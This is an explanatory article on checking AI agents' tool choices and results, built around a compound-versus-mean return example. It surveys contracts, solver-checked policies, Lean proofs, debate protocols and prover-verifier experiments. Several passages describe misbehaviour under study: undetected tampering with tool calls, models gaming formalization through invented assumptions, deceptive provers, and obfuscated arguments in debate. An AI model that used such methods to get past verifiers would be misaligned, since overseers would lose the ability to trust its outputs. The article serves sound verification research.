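A tool's name appears at a known place in the tool call, so the verifier can check that place every time instead of relying on random samples. The strength of the evidence from each check depends on the shortfall δ. In honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B on one type of processor, fewer than 1 in 1,000 scored tokens had a shortfall above 0.12, and fewer than 1 in 10,000 had one above 1.93. A shortfall of 5 at the tool's name would therefore be strong evidence of tampering. A shortfall of 0.3, as in the example above, would be unusual but could come from rounding, so a provider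 could occasionally swap two tools with nearly equal totals without leaving clear evidence.

Karvonen and colleagues didn't test their method on software that forces the output into a fixed format, as OpenAI's strict mode does for tool calls. A verifier would have to apply the same restriction in its rerun, or genuine calls could look wrong.

Faulty services can change tool calls without intent to deceive. Karvonen and colleagues cite a comparison by Moonshot AI, which makes the model Kimi K2, in which some companies' versions were only 61% to 72% similar to the reference in tool-calling behaviour. Replay could help a customer tell whether an odd tool call came from the model or from a faulty service. But if the model itself confuses the two return tools, the rerun will also call the mean tool, and the check will pass.

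## How can the choice of tool be checked?

Neither a proof nor a rerun reveals that the model misunderstood the question. To detect that mistake, a verifier must compare the call with something outside the model's own run. It can use rules fixed beforehand, a direct test of the answer, a formal translation of the question, or the choices of other tools and models. The investment example is hard for all of these methods because both tools for calculating returns accept the same list and produce a plausible percentage.

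### Rules fixed before the call

Rules can go further than a schema check by using what the system already knows. *ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) attaches a contract to every tool. The runtime keeps a set of trusted facts, each with a name, a value and a type. A tool's precondition lists what the set must contain before the model may call the tool. Its postcondition sets requirements for the structure, format and range of the result, and the runtime discards any result that doesn't meet them.

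The contracts also affect which tool the system picks. A ranking model first gives each candidate tool t a probability p(t). The runtime then removes the tools whose preconditions fail and rescales the rest:

p*(t) = p(t) · 1{S meets t's precondition} / Σᵤ p(u) · 1{S meets u's precondition}.

Suppose the ranking gives the mean tool a probability of 50%, the compound tool 30% and a currency converter 20%. The converter needs a second currency, which the user never mentioned, so the runtime removes the converter. The mean tool's probability then rises to 0.5/0.8 = 62.5% and the compound tool's to 37.5%. The rule has excluded a useless tool, but it has also made the wrong choice, the mean tool, more likely. A postcondition that requires a percentage above −100% would not catch the error, because it accepts both the mean tool's 15% and the compound tool's 9.54%.

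With GPT-5.2, ToolGate completed 90.0% of the financial analysis tasks in MCP-Universe, a benchmark built on real tools. The best competing method completed 85.0%, and a plain loop of reasoning and tool calls completed 65.0%. All the published percentages for these tasks are multiples of 2.5, which suggests that there were 40 tasks, so ToolGate completed two more than the best competitor. ToolGate also searches for tools and ranks them in its own way, so the contracts may not account for the whole gain.

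Rules can also express a company's policies. *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents* (Winston, Winston and Just, 2026) translated an airline's policy into logic. Before each tool call, the solver Z3, a program that determines whether a set of conditions can all hold at once, checked the call against the policy. If the conditions contradicted each other, the runtime blocked the call and prompted the model to revise its plan.

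The test used GPT-4.1, now an old model, on 50 customer service tasks. Among calls that would change something, such as a booking, the solver reduced the share that were invalid from about half to 29%. The model also made somewhat fewer correct calls with the solver, and its overall success rate rose only slightly.

Translating the policy into logic was difficult. An automatic tool produced about 600 lines, and a language model judged that they covered around 95% of the policy, but many rules were too loose. One of them allowed cancellations within 24 hours of booking. Let w mean that the customer booked within the last 24 hours, and a that the cancellation is allowed. The tool had written

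w → a.

If the booking is three days old, w is false, and the formula holds whether a is true or false. The solver only searches for a consistent combination of values, so it can set a to true and allow the cancellation. To block late cancellations, the policy also needs ¬w → ¬a. People reading the English sentence assume this second condition without noticing. Winston and colleagues had to find missing conditions like this one by hand.

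A policy for the investment example could have the same gap. "If the user asks about growth, the compound tool is allowed" doesn't block the mean tool. "If the user asks about growth, the mean tool is not allowed" would block it, but the runtime must first determine whether the user asked about growth. In the airline system, a language model extracts such values from the conversation and passes them to the solver. If that model interprets "average yearly return" as the arithmetic mean, it classifies the question as not about growth, and the solver allows the mean tool even though it has applied the policy correctly.

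### Exact programs with uncertain inputs

The same failure can affect any exact program whose inputs come from a model. *If an LLM Extracts the Inputs, Is Your Deterministic Score Really Deterministic?* (hexisteme, 2026) describes a case from the author's own software. A language model read web pages and filled in a form about a candidate, such as a software library, and an ordinary program turned the form into a score out of 100. The program always gave the same score for the same form, so its output looked objective. One candidate scored 94 and received the verdict "ADOPT" based on nine unverified web claims and one verified fact. A rule that required a minimum number of facts didn't help, because the program still counted the nine claims towards the score.

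hexisteme changed the program in three ways:

- A value counts as a fact only if the software fetched it from an approved website.
- An unverified value can't raise the score.
- Bad news lowers the score whether or not anyone has verified it.

The same candidate then received the verdict "AVOID". The evidence is one developer's account, but the underlying point follows from logic alone. hexisteme also acknowledges that a model can fetch the right page and still misreport it or omit a contradicting value. Fetching the page again during the check would expose some of these errors.

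A financial calculation can hide uncertainty in the same way. Suppose the model can't read the last value on a scanned statement clearly and can only narrow it to between 110 and 130. If it enters 120, the compound tool returns 9.54% with no warning, although the true rate could be anything from 4.88% to 14.02%. A proof of execution, a receipt and a contract check would all pass. If the runtime had this range, it could run the tool at both ends and report the two results.

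### Checking the answer instead of the choice

If a verifier can test the answer directly, it doesn't matter which tool produced it. The compound tool's 9.54% satisfies 100 × (1 + r)² = 120, apart from rounding, and the mean tool's 15% doesn't. The verifier needs no record of the tool call, and a lucky guess of 9.54% would also pass.

The check still needs a tolerance for rounding and a lower limit on r. A rate rounded to two decimal places can be off by 0.005 percentage points, which changes the final value by about 0.011. With that tolerance, the verifier accepts 9.54% (119.990) and rejects 9.55% (120.012). The equation also has a second solution, because squaring removes the sign of 1 + r. At −209.54%, 1 + r is −1.0954, and its square is again about 1.2, so a verifier that checked only the equation would accept this rate from a dishonest prover. The specification must therefore also require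 r ≥ −100%, because nobody can lose more than the whole of this investment.

Some research systems rely on this approach entirely. Ding and colleagues point to FunSearch, in which a language model proposes programs and an evaluator runs them, and AlphaTensor, which searches for faster ways to multiply matrices and accepts only algebraically valid ones. The evaluator discards bad proposals, so most of them can be bad without doing harm. A tool-using system could work the same way. If the 15% fails, the runtime requests another attempt until an answer passes. Extra attempts don't make a wrong answer more likely to pass an exact check, but they do with a random check such as Freivalds', so the verifier then has to run more rounds.

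Checking an answer does not show what else the tool did. If the model used a program that also uploaded the user's bank statement, 9.54% would still satisfy the equation. Permissions and side effects therefore need rules like those described above, even when the answer is easy to test.

Often the only available check is a set of examples. Programmers test code by running it on inputs with known outputs, but code can pass every test and still fail on other inputs. *SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens on 500 real programming problems. Claude Opus 4.8 produced patches that passed all the hidden tests on 85.0% of the problems. Language models then audited the passing patches by searching for inputs on which they behaved differently from the known correct patches. The researchers counted a difference only if a new test failed on the model's patch and passed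 on the correct one. After the audit, only 58.2% of the problems still counted as solved, so nearly a third of the patches that had passed were wrong.

A formal specification covers every input it permits, not just the tested ones, but someone has to derive it from the user's words. In the investment example, whoever wrote the equation had already decided that "average yearly return" meant the constant rate that turns 100 into 120.

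### Translating the question into a formal statement

EG-VAR, a system that Ren (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning*, describes, makes this translation an explicit step. It answers questions about tables, and it uses the proof checker Lean to accept or reject each answer. For the question "Which crater has the largest diameter?", it works as follows:

1. A language model translates the question into a formal goal, which is to find a crater e and a number v such that v is the largest value in the diameter column and belongs to e.
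2. The model requests a tool call. The runtime searches the table and finds 78 km in the row for Cleopatra. The runtime, not the model, adds this result to the proof as an attested fact.
3. A rule written beforehand for this table establishes that the "name" column identifies the craters. It turns the fact about a row into a fact about a crater.
4. The model writes a proof that the attested facts and the table's rules imply the goal.
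5. Lean checks the proof. If it is valid, the system labels the answer "VERIFIED". If the model can't produce a valid proof within a limited number of attempts, the system gives no answer.

Anyone can check the proof file later without running the language model again. The model can't invent a tool result, because only the runtime can add attested facts. It also can't ignore a result that conflicts with what it would otherwise answer. In one test, Ren changed Egypt's population in a table to 12 and asked whether Egypt or Yemen had more people. Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked up both values with its tools and answered "Egypt" in all three attempts. EG-VAR answered "Yemen", as the table required. That answer was faithful to the source but false, because the altered table was wrong.

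In the main test, EG-VAR answered all 120 table questions correctly, while the same model with the same tools but without Lean answered 114 correctly (95%). But EG-VAR was given a ready-made formal goal for each question, so it didn't have to translate the questions itself. Ren had also chosen questions that were unambiguous.

The ready-made goals account for part of the five-point lead. One question about a table with both dates and times of day was "Which time has the lowest local magnitude?" The reference answer was a date. The model without Lean gave a time of day, while EG-VAR gave the date because its goal already specified the date column. One model drafted the goals, another reviewed them, and Lean checked their form. Ren looked at the acceptance rates and recurring problems but did not edit individual goals.

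In a second test, the language model had to translate the 120 questions itself. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| Outcome | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 101 (84.2%) | 105 (87.5%) |
| Another defensible reading, which the translator had recorded | 5 (4.2%) | 5 (4.2%) |
| Error in the benchmark itself | 2 (1.7%) | 2 (1.7%) |
| Wrong translation, accepted proof | 4 (3.3%) | 2 (1.7%) |
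| Lean accepted no proof, so no answer | 3 (2.5%) | 6 (5.0%) |
| The system gave up | 5 (4.2%) | 0 (0.0%) |

The often-quoted translation error rates of 3.3% and 1.7% are in the fourth row, but the first row matters just as much to a user. With its own translations, the system matched the reference answer on 84.2% of questions, compared with 95% for the plain model with tools. However, most of its failures are visible, because it gives no answer or records which reading it chose. Ren ran Opus only on the nine questions where Sonnet had mistranslated or given up, so the Opus column relies on the assumption that Opus would do as well as Sonnet on the other 111.

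The wrong translations resemble the confusion between the two return tools:

- Asked how many hurricanes occurred in September, the translator required the month column to equal "September" exactly, although it contained entries such as "September 1979". The system answered 9 instead of 19.
- Asked for the average market value of the top five oil and gas companies, it dropped "top five" and averaged all of them.
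- Asked about total goals, it used the column for league goals and answered 6 instead of 7.
- Asked about mountains in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, it left out the country and added a condition that every row of the table satisfied.

Each answer came with a valid proof. *EG-VAR*, a shorter companion abstract, divides verified but wrong answers into gaps in the evidence, gaps in the deduction, and mistranslations. Lean and the runtime guard against both kinds of gap but not against mistranslations.

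The investment question could go wrong in this way. Suppose the table has a column of yearly changes with the values 50 and −20. EG-VAR's formal vocabulary includes the mean of a column, so a translator could set the goal "find the mean of the yearly changes". The runtime would attest to the mean, Lean would accept the proof, and the user would receive 15% with the label "VERIFIED". The vocabulary Ren lists has no ready-made term for a compound rate, which makes this mistranslation more likely.

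The translation leaves a record that a reviewer can inspect. For the companies question, the translator recorded that it interpreted "top five companies" as a plain average, and a reviewer could have objected. For the Congo question, it recorded a filter by country that was missing from the goal. A simple program could detect such a contradiction, though Ren has not added one yet.

A translator might also distort a question to make its proof easier. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on logic puzzles in Lean. When one model translated and proved in a single step, this kind of gaming was rare, even under conditions designed to provoke it. When the two steps were separate, GPT-5 sometimes invented assumptions while writing the proof, which were revealed by comparing the proof with the original translation. DeepSeek-R1 instead mistranslated premises in the first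 step, and a language model used as a judge did not detect this. Both models are now old, but the difference between the two errors doesn't depend on their ability, because there is no earlier formal version to compare a translation with, only the question in ordinary language.

### How well models write specifications

In the largest test of this step, Ma and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 the 500 programming problems under several conditions, using three verification systems. When the model had to write its own specification and prove its code against it, it solved no more problems than it did without a specification. When it received a correct specification, the average success rate rose from 85.0% to 95.1%. Telling it only which parts of the program to change raised the rate to 88.2%, about a third of that gain.

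The model had little trouble with the proofs but more trouble with the specifications. Requiring a valid proof against its own specification changed the success rate by at most 1.6 percentage points. When its only task was to write a specification and an example program that satisfied it, an average of 56% of the specifications passed an audit.

| Problem with the specification | Share of specifications, averaged over the three systems |
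|---|---|
| Leaves part of the required behaviour out | 42.5% |
| Rejects correct behaviour | 13.1% |
| Accepts faulty code for the functions it does cover | 3.9% |
| Excludes inputs that the code should handle | 3.1% |
| Makes false assumptions about existing code | 1.9% |

(A specification can have several of these problems.) It was therefore rare to prove only the easy case, such as proving that a return tool is correct for constant growth. Far more often, the specification was right about the functions it covered but covered too few, like the equation for r without the condition r ≥ −100%.

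The auditors were language models, so these rates are estimates, but the audit results correlated with whether the model's patches succeeded. When a patch failed, 92% of the model's specifications also failed the audit, compared with 51% when the patch succeeded. The auditors had not seen the patches or the test results.

Ma and colleagues required each specification in their benchmark to accept a correct program and reject the original faulty one. They then introduced small errors into the correct program and checked that the specification rejected the altered versions. These tests need a known correct solution, which a person asking a new question doesn't have.

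The user may still know the right answer to a simpler question. Suppose an investment goes from 100 to 150 in one year and back to 100 the next. She knows her money didn't grow, so the right answer is 0%. The compound tool returns 0%. The mean tool returns (50% − 33.3%)/2, or about 8.3%, because the second year's loss of 50 is a third of 150. If the system showed her this case before answering, she could reject the mean without knowing either formula. A test on a list that grows by 10% every year wouldn't help her choose, because both tools return 10%.

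### Comparing tools and models

A system can also run both return tools. They give 15% and 9.54%, so the choice matters for this list. The system can't tell from the results which tool is right, but the difference is a good reason to ask the user what she means. A second calculator call takes almost no time or compute. For a payment, running both tools would send the money twice, so the system has to compare the proposed calls before running either.

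Two tools that agree may both be wrong in the same way, so comparing them helps only if they differ in the respect that might be wrong. For example, two tools from different companies that both calculate the mean would both return 15%. Comparing them would expose a programming error in one, but not a wrong definition that they share.

*It's LIT! Reliability-Optimized LLMs with Inspectable Tools* (Zhang, Donnelly and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for a model to compare tools before running them. The model proposes up to four sequences of tool calls, adds up a preset penalty for each tool, and usually picks the sequence with the lowest total. A tool has a higher penalty if it is unreliable on some inputs, hard to debug or complicated to call. One question was how many patent applications would succeed in the first months of 2013. A statistical forecast had a penalty of 13.2, while averaging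 the rates for the same months in earlier years had a penalty of 6, so the model chose the average.

That choice is easier for a person to inspect, but the costs don't establish that it gives the better forecast, because they describe the tools in general, not how well each one fits the question. The two return tools are equally simple and easy to debug, so their costs would be about the same. Zhang and colleagues describe a calculator as completely reliable only when it receives the correct inputs.

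Another possibility is to ask several models to choose independently and take the majority. Suppose each model confuses the two return tools on 5% of questions. If their errors were independent, at least two of three models would be wrong on

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

of questions. But suppose that 4% of questions are worded in a way that misleads every model, and that each model errs independently on about 1% of the rest. Each model is still wrong 5% of the time, yet the majority is now wrong on just over 4% of questions. The two extra models have achieved almost nothing.

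The models are likely to make the same errors in tool choice, because they are given the same question and the same tool descriptions. Many models were also trained on similar texts, in which "average" often means the arithmetic mean.

Ren's results include a few errors that coincided. On the question about total goals, Sonnet wrongly answered 6 both when it used the tools freely and when it translated the question for Lean, so comparing the two answers would have seemed to confirm the error. Two of Sonnet's four mistranslations also persisted when Opus translated the questions. Four cases are too few to estimate how often errors coincide, and both models come from Anthropic. Ren has built a version in which three translators work without seeing each other's output, but has not tested it.

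Disagreement between models is a more useful signal than agreement. If one model translates the question into a mean and another into a compound rate, the system has found an ambiguity and can ask the user which was meant. If all of them choose the mean, that shows the wording suggests a mean, and they may all be wrong for that reason.

### Can a judgement be proved?

The company o1Labs, which develops cryptographic proofs for AI agents, rejects trying to prove that an agent's choices are good. Its *The Missing Layer in Agentic AI* states, "You can't cryptographically prove a judgment call and you don't need to." Instead, the company proposes that a person approve a policy, such as a spending limit or a list of permitted trading partners, and that every action pass through a checkpoint that enforces it. A proof then shows that the checkpoint applied the policy correctly. For example, an investor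 could verify that a fund's trading agent kept to its limits without seeing the fund's positions.

This limits the damage a bad choice can do, which may be enough for payments and trades. It doesn't help much when the user asks a question. A sensible policy for the investment example might permit only calculations on the user's own data, and both return tools comply with it. o1Labs also insists that people approve the policy in the form the software enforces, because approving a plain-language summary would mean trusting its translation into that form. The airline rule about cancellations shows the risk, since its English version was clear but its formal version permitted what the English one was meant to prevent. But few people could have found the missing half of the rule by reading 600 lines of logic.

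Ren takes the opposite view and calls the difficulty "a curation gap, not an expressive limit". On this view, formal language can express most factual questions, but someone still has to define the terms and describe the data sources. That person does this once for each source, and the result can be reused for every later question. Ren expects this work to become easier as more data comes with formal descriptions.

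The Securities and Exchange Commission's formula for mutual fund returns supports Ren's view, because anyone can use it to check a fund's figure with a calculator. Many other judgements that tools depend on could become precise in the same way, such as which customers count as active or when a delivery is late. Someone still has to make each judgement, but an identifiable author makes it once and in public.

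This works less well for the last step, deciding whether a particular person's words fall under a particular definition. Ma and colleagues had the original problem descriptions, the tests and the correct patches, but still write that nothing can guarantee that a specification matches an intention expressed in ordinary language.

For a question this simple, the user can take that step herself. If the system tells her that it will look for the constant yearly rate that turns 100 into 120 in two years, she can recognise whether that is her question, without reading Lean or knowing that "mean" and "compound" are different tools. Once she has confirmed it, checking the 15% against the equation is enough to reject it, whichever tool or model produced it.

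## What can be proved when the answer depends on human judgement or outside data?

When the user in the investment example confirms that she wants the constant yearly rate, she supplies a fact that no program could have calculated. Theorists would call her an oracle, a source that a computation can query but whose answers it can't derive. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) counts human judgements, search results, sensor readings and replies from other companies' software as oracle answers. An agent that reads documents or the web may need thousands of these answers for a single result.

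When a result depends on human judgement or outside data, a verifier can sometimes check it with only a few queries of its own to that source, called an oracle. The verifier needs either a second prover that argues against the first, or a computation or oracle of a special kind.

### Why ordinary proofs stop at an oracle

Sum-check and GKR turn every step of a computation into a polynomial equation, so someone has to know the rule for each step. Suppose a company asks a model whether most of 10,000 customer letters are complaints. A zkVM can prove that the labels were counted correctly, because counting is addition. But whether a letter is a complaint depends on how a person would read it, and nobody has an equation for that. The prover can only supply the labels as inputs, as it would a share price, and the proof doesn't show that they are right.

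*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) cites a result by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover method works for all computations with an oracle. To see why, suppose the question is whether an odd number of letters are complaints. One wrong label reverses the answer, so a verifier that reads only a few letters will almost always miss the error.

### Two provers that contradict each other

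In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI models argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge. They hoped that a false argument would have a weak point that the opponent would show to the judge. But their theoretical analysis allowed the honest debater unlimited computing power, so a real model might be unable to win when arguing for the true answer.

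Brown-Cohen and colleagues removed this assumption with doubly-efficient debate, in which the honest prover and the verifier both have limited time. Their simplest protocol has four steps:

1. Prover A carries out the whole computation and writes down every step, including its prediction of each human judgement.
2. Prover B does the same work and names one step of A's that it considers wrong.
3. The verifier reads only that step and the earlier values it depends on. If the step is a judgement, the verifier asks a person.
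4. A wins if the step is correct, and B wins if it isn't.

A labels all 10,000 letters, and B might object to the label on letter 7,312. A person then settles the debate by reading only that letter. This works even for the odd-or-even question, because B needs to find only one wrong label.

If the computation takes T steps, the honest prover needs time proportional to T log T. The verifier needs time proportional to l log T, where l is the length of an oracle query. It makes a fixed number of these queries, however large T is. These bounds hold when the verifier can cross-examine the provers, meaning it can question separate copies of a prover and read selected parts of the record. Without cross-examination, the provers narrow down the dispute by repeatedly halving it, as in refereed delegation, and the verifier's time grows with the memory the computation uses.

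The theorem holds even if the dishonest prover has unlimited computing power. The honest prover, however, must be able to do the entire computation and predict accurately how people would judge each step. People must also be able, in principle, to check every step of the written argument. When they can't, a dishonest model may quickly produce an argument whose flaw would take its opponent an impossibly long time to find. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

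Debate also needs a model that argues for the truth. The theorem proves that an honest strategy exists and wins, but not that training produces a model that follows it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues intend people to judge debates only during training. Afterwards, the system trusts A's answer unless B objects, so a user depends on the training having worked.

#### Judges who disagree

When people may disagree about a judgement, such as whether a letter is a complaint, Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat it as a random draw from a population of raters. For example, prover A states that three quarters of raters would call the letter a complaint, and the two provers jointly draw a label with that probability. If prover B disputes that figure, it stops the debate, and the verifier asks actual raters.

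The number of ratings required grows with K², where K measures how strongly small shifts in the raters' opinions can change the result. K is small for an average and large for the odd-or-even question. The number of ratings doesn't grow with the number of letters, but with K = 1 the published formula requires about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. The machine-checked version of the proof uses different constants, but the number would have to be far smaller for the protocol to be practical.

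#### Debating the choice of tool

Debate can also check the choice of tool. In another version of the protocol, A first proposes a plan and justifies each part, and B may object to a justification. In the investment example, A might write, "The user wants to know how fast her money grew, so average the yearly changes." If B objects to this step, a person only has to decide whether the second half of the sentence follows from the first.

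The theorem helps only if that person knows the difference between the two averages, because it defines a correct answer by human judgement.

### One prover and a result that survives some errors

Chen and colleagues doubt that a truthful and equally able opponent will always be available, so they use only one prover. Their main condition is robustness. A computation is ε-robust if its result stays the same whenever at most a share ε of the oracle's answers is wrong. The protocol that needs the least from the verifier works as follows:

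1. The prover runs the computation, records every oracle question with its answer, and commits to the list with a tree of hashes.
2. It gives a short proof that the program, when it receives these answers, asks exactly these questions and returns the claimed result.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random. The prover reveals them, and the verifier puts the same questions to the oracle itself.

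After step 2, the prover can cheat only by recording false oracle answers. If at most a fraction ε of them are false, the result is still correct because the computation is robust. If more are false, the random checks are likely to find one.

With ε = 5%, the protocol makes 40 checks, which have about a 13% chance (0.95⁴⁰) of missing every false answer. By the spot-checking formula, 59 checks lower this chance to just under 5%, and a person then reads 59 letters instead of 10,000.

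However, the question about the letters isn't automatically robust. If 4,990 letters are complaints, 11 wrong labels are enough to create a false majority, and 59 checks would find one of them only about 6% of the time. The verifier can avoid this by requiring a margin, such as accepting the claim "most letters are complaints" only if the committed labels include at least 5,500 complaints. If it accepts a false claim under this rule, at least 500 labels (5%) must be wrong, because at most 5,000 letters really are complaints. But the verifier can no longer confirm a true majority of 5,200.

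An agent's questions often depend on earlier answers. For example, an agent may read a customer's second letter only if the first was a complaint, so one false label can change many later questions. To allow for this, the definition of robustness counts only the answers that the prover falsified, not the later questions that changed as a result.

Chen and colleagues also give two protocols that are secure against provers with unlimited computing power. These use an interactive proof of proximity, in which the verifier reads a few entries of a long list and rejects it if it is far from every valid list. If later questions depend on earlier answers, the prover must first send a checksum of each batch of answers. Otherwise it could switch between several lists that are all nearly correct.

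### An oracle that follows a polynomial

The other condition concerns the oracle. Suppose the oracle is a table of two fund prices, 5 at position 0 and 4 at position 1. The line P(t) = 5 − t passes through both. A program looks up the two prices, and a dishonest prover claims that they are 5 and 6. The prover must also encode its answers as a line, which is 5 + t. The verifier picks a random point, say 7, and queries the oracle for P(7), which is −2. The prover's line gives 12 at that point, so the verifier rejects the claim.

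In general, the prover encodes its questions as a polynomial Q and its answers as a polynomial A. It commits to both and proves that the program, with these questions and answers, returns the claimed result. The verifier then tests whether

A(u) = P(Q(u))

at one random point u. For a program with S steps and an oracle of degree d, both sides have degree at most S·d. A false A therefore passes with probability at most S·d/|F|, where |F| is the size of the field. With a million steps, a degree of 30 and a field of size 2¹²⁸, this is about 10⁻³¹. One query tests all the answers together, so the result may depend on every one of them.

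But the oracle has to give values for positions that aren't in the table. Although the table has no position 7, P(7) is −6 × 5 + 7 × 4, which combines both prices. Any database can be converted into a polynomial in this way, but the polynomial's value at a random point generally depends on every entry. The verifier therefore needs someone it trusts to calculate that value from the complete database.

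The table below gives the complexity bounds that Chen and colleagues prove, omitting constant and logarithmic factors. Here n is the length of the input, ℓ is the number of oracle questions in the computation, and D is the length of the computation's longest chain of steps. If the questions depend on each other, d is the number of levels they form. The soundness error against a prover with unlimited computing power is 2^(−σ).

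| Setting | Provers covered | Verifier's oracle queries | Rounds | Verifier's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, independent questions | All | σ/ε | D | σ(εℓD + 1/ε + n) |
| Robust, dependent questions | All | σd/ε | dD | σd(εℓD + 1/ε + n) |
| Robust, any questions | Limited computing power | 1/ε | Constant | 1/ε + n |
| Low-degree oracle | Limited computing power | 1 | log n | n |

For the robust case with limited provers, the theorem guarantees only that the soundness error is at most 1/2 in a single run, so greater certainty requires more checks. Security against all provers takes much more time, because the running time includes the term εℓD. For 10,000 letters and ε = 5%, this term is 500 times the length of the longest chain.

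### Tool calls that meet neither condition

Many ordinary tool calls are neither robust nor answered by a polynomial:

- *A decisive lookup.* One wrong final value changes the compound rate in the investment example. A price server also has no answer for a random point in a finite field.
- *A search for one item.* If the company asks whether any of the 10,000 letters contains a threat, a single false label can hide it.
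- *An action.* The verifier can't check a payment by making it again.
- *A source that changes.* A second web search may return different pages, so an honest prover could fail the check.

Debate would help with the threatening letter, since an honest opponent could point to it. For checking a price or a payment, a signed response from the bank or exchange works better.

Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy, such as asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer, could make many tasks robust. They leave a formal account to future work. A majority vote among people, like one among models, would fail if most of them made the same mistake.

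The tool choice in the investment example isn't robust either, because the whole answer depends on one judgement about whether the user meant a compounded rate. No protocol can reduce the number of questions the verifier must ask, since there is only one. Chen and colleagues' verifier also needs a description of the program in advance, so their proofs take the choice of program as given. They name verification without one as an open problem.

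### Tests with language models

Researchers first used the roles of prover and verifier mainly to train models, in prover–verifier games that teach a model to write solutions a weaker verifier can check. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites a 2024 finding by Kirchner and colleagues that this training also made solutions easier for people to check under time pressure. Other experiments from 2023 and 2024 compared debate with consultancy, in which a judge questions a single model that argues for one answer. Judges were less accurate with consultancy than with debate when researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time.

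#### Models as verifiers

*Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) tested a dialogue between two models with no special training. The prover answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five separate claims. The verifier accepts the answer, rejects it, or questions the claim it finds weakest, for up to 12 turns. An answer counts as reliable if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it.

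The researchers used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test across many subjects. All the models in the table now have newer successors.

| Test | Prover and verifier | Counted as reliable | Correct among these | Correct among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 43% | 97.6% | 62.8% |
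| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite | 57% | 97.3% | 90.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 59.0% | 31.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | 67% | 41.4% | 37.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 15.2% | 22.3% |

In the last row, the answers the verifier accepted were correct less often than the others. Sedoc and colleagues think that Haiku questioned claims it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't judge. They describe such a collapse as a warning that requires no known answers. But calculating the gap in accuracy between the two groups requires the correct answers, so a user with a new question wouldn't see the warning.

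A simpler method, asking Sonnet each question eight times with no verifier, did about as well on GPQA Diamond. All eight answers agreed on 72% of questions, and Sonnet was correct on 91.5% of those. A version of the dialogue with Haiku that required at least one challenge approved 65% of answers, of which 89.9% were correct, and used about six calls instead of eight. The two methods caught different errors. The dialogue withheld approval from 8 of the 12 answers that were unanimous but wrong.

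All these tests assume that the prover defends the answer it judges best. Zhang and colleagues added two in which they told the prover to defend a wrong answer, and the verifier rejected most of those defences. Neither test bounds how often a prover more skilled at deception would succeed, so the soundness error remains unknown.

#### Models as provers

Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof*, tested a language-model agent in the opposite role, as the prover. Their benchmark, Merlin-Bench, tests whether the agent can convince a verifier of a true claim. The verifier is an exact program with a soundness error of at most 2⁻²³.

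A prover can show that two networks differ in more than the labels on their points. The verifier secretly picks one of the two at random, shuffles its labels and asks which network it was. A capable prover can always answer correctly when the networks differ in this way, but any prover can only guess when they are the same apart from their labels. The probability of guessing correctly 23 times in a row is 2⁻²³.

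The benchmark has 100 tasks. The table shows average scores over three runs for two of the ten models tested.

| Kind of task | Tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a certificate and submit it once | 36 | 25.0 | 19.7 |
| Answer random challenges over several rounds | 40 | 21.0 | 9.3 |
| Use a practical proof tool such as Lean | 24 | 16.0 | 12.3 |
| Total | 100 | 62.0 | 41.3 |

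Completeness assumes that the prover follows the procedure, and these agents often didn't. On the 40 tasks with several rounds, Sol made errors using the protocol or its tools in 17.5% of runs, and Terra in 45%. Sol failed eight tasks despite finding the right method, and Terra failed seven that way. So when a verifier rejects an agent's proof, the claim may still be true.

The scores partly reflect how Shu and colleagues chose the tasks. They kept only those that Sol could solve within ten minutes when given a reference solution, and that at least one weaker model failed. All the tasks have exact definitions, so the results don't show how well agents can prove claims that rest on human judgement.

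### A human verifier who tires and errs

In the theorems on debate and on single provers, the verifier is an algorithm and people only answer its queries. Zhang and colleagues study a person who does the checking herself and sometimes makes mistakes. She questions one part of the model's argument at a time. She accepts the claim once enough checks have passed, and rejects it as soon as one fails or she runs out of time.

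For every check, the guarantee needs an upper limit on the probability that the check passes a false claim, and another on the probability that the person carries it out incorrectly. Both limits must hold whatever happened earlier in the conversation. Choosing what to check at random can provide the first limit. For example, if a conference schedule has 100 requirements and breaks at least one, checking a randomly chosen requirement exposes the problem with probability at least 1/100. A question that only asks the model to explain itself has no such limit, so the answer doesn't count as evidence.

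More checks make a false claim less likely to pass, but also give the person more chances to reject a true one. Suppose each check exposes a false claim half the time, as one round of Freivalds' check does, and the person makes a mistake in 2% of checks. A false claim then passes each check with probability at most 52%, and a true one with probability at least 98%.

| Number of checks | False claim accepted, at most | True claim accepted, at least |
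|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.3% | 92.2% |
| 5 | 3.8% | 90.4% |
| 6 | 2.0% | 88.6% |

If the user wants to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones, only a review of exactly five checks is certain to meet both targets. At an error rate of 3%, no number of checks is certain to meet both. Results are worse in practice because the model may also answer a fair question inadequately, which further lowers the figures in the last column.

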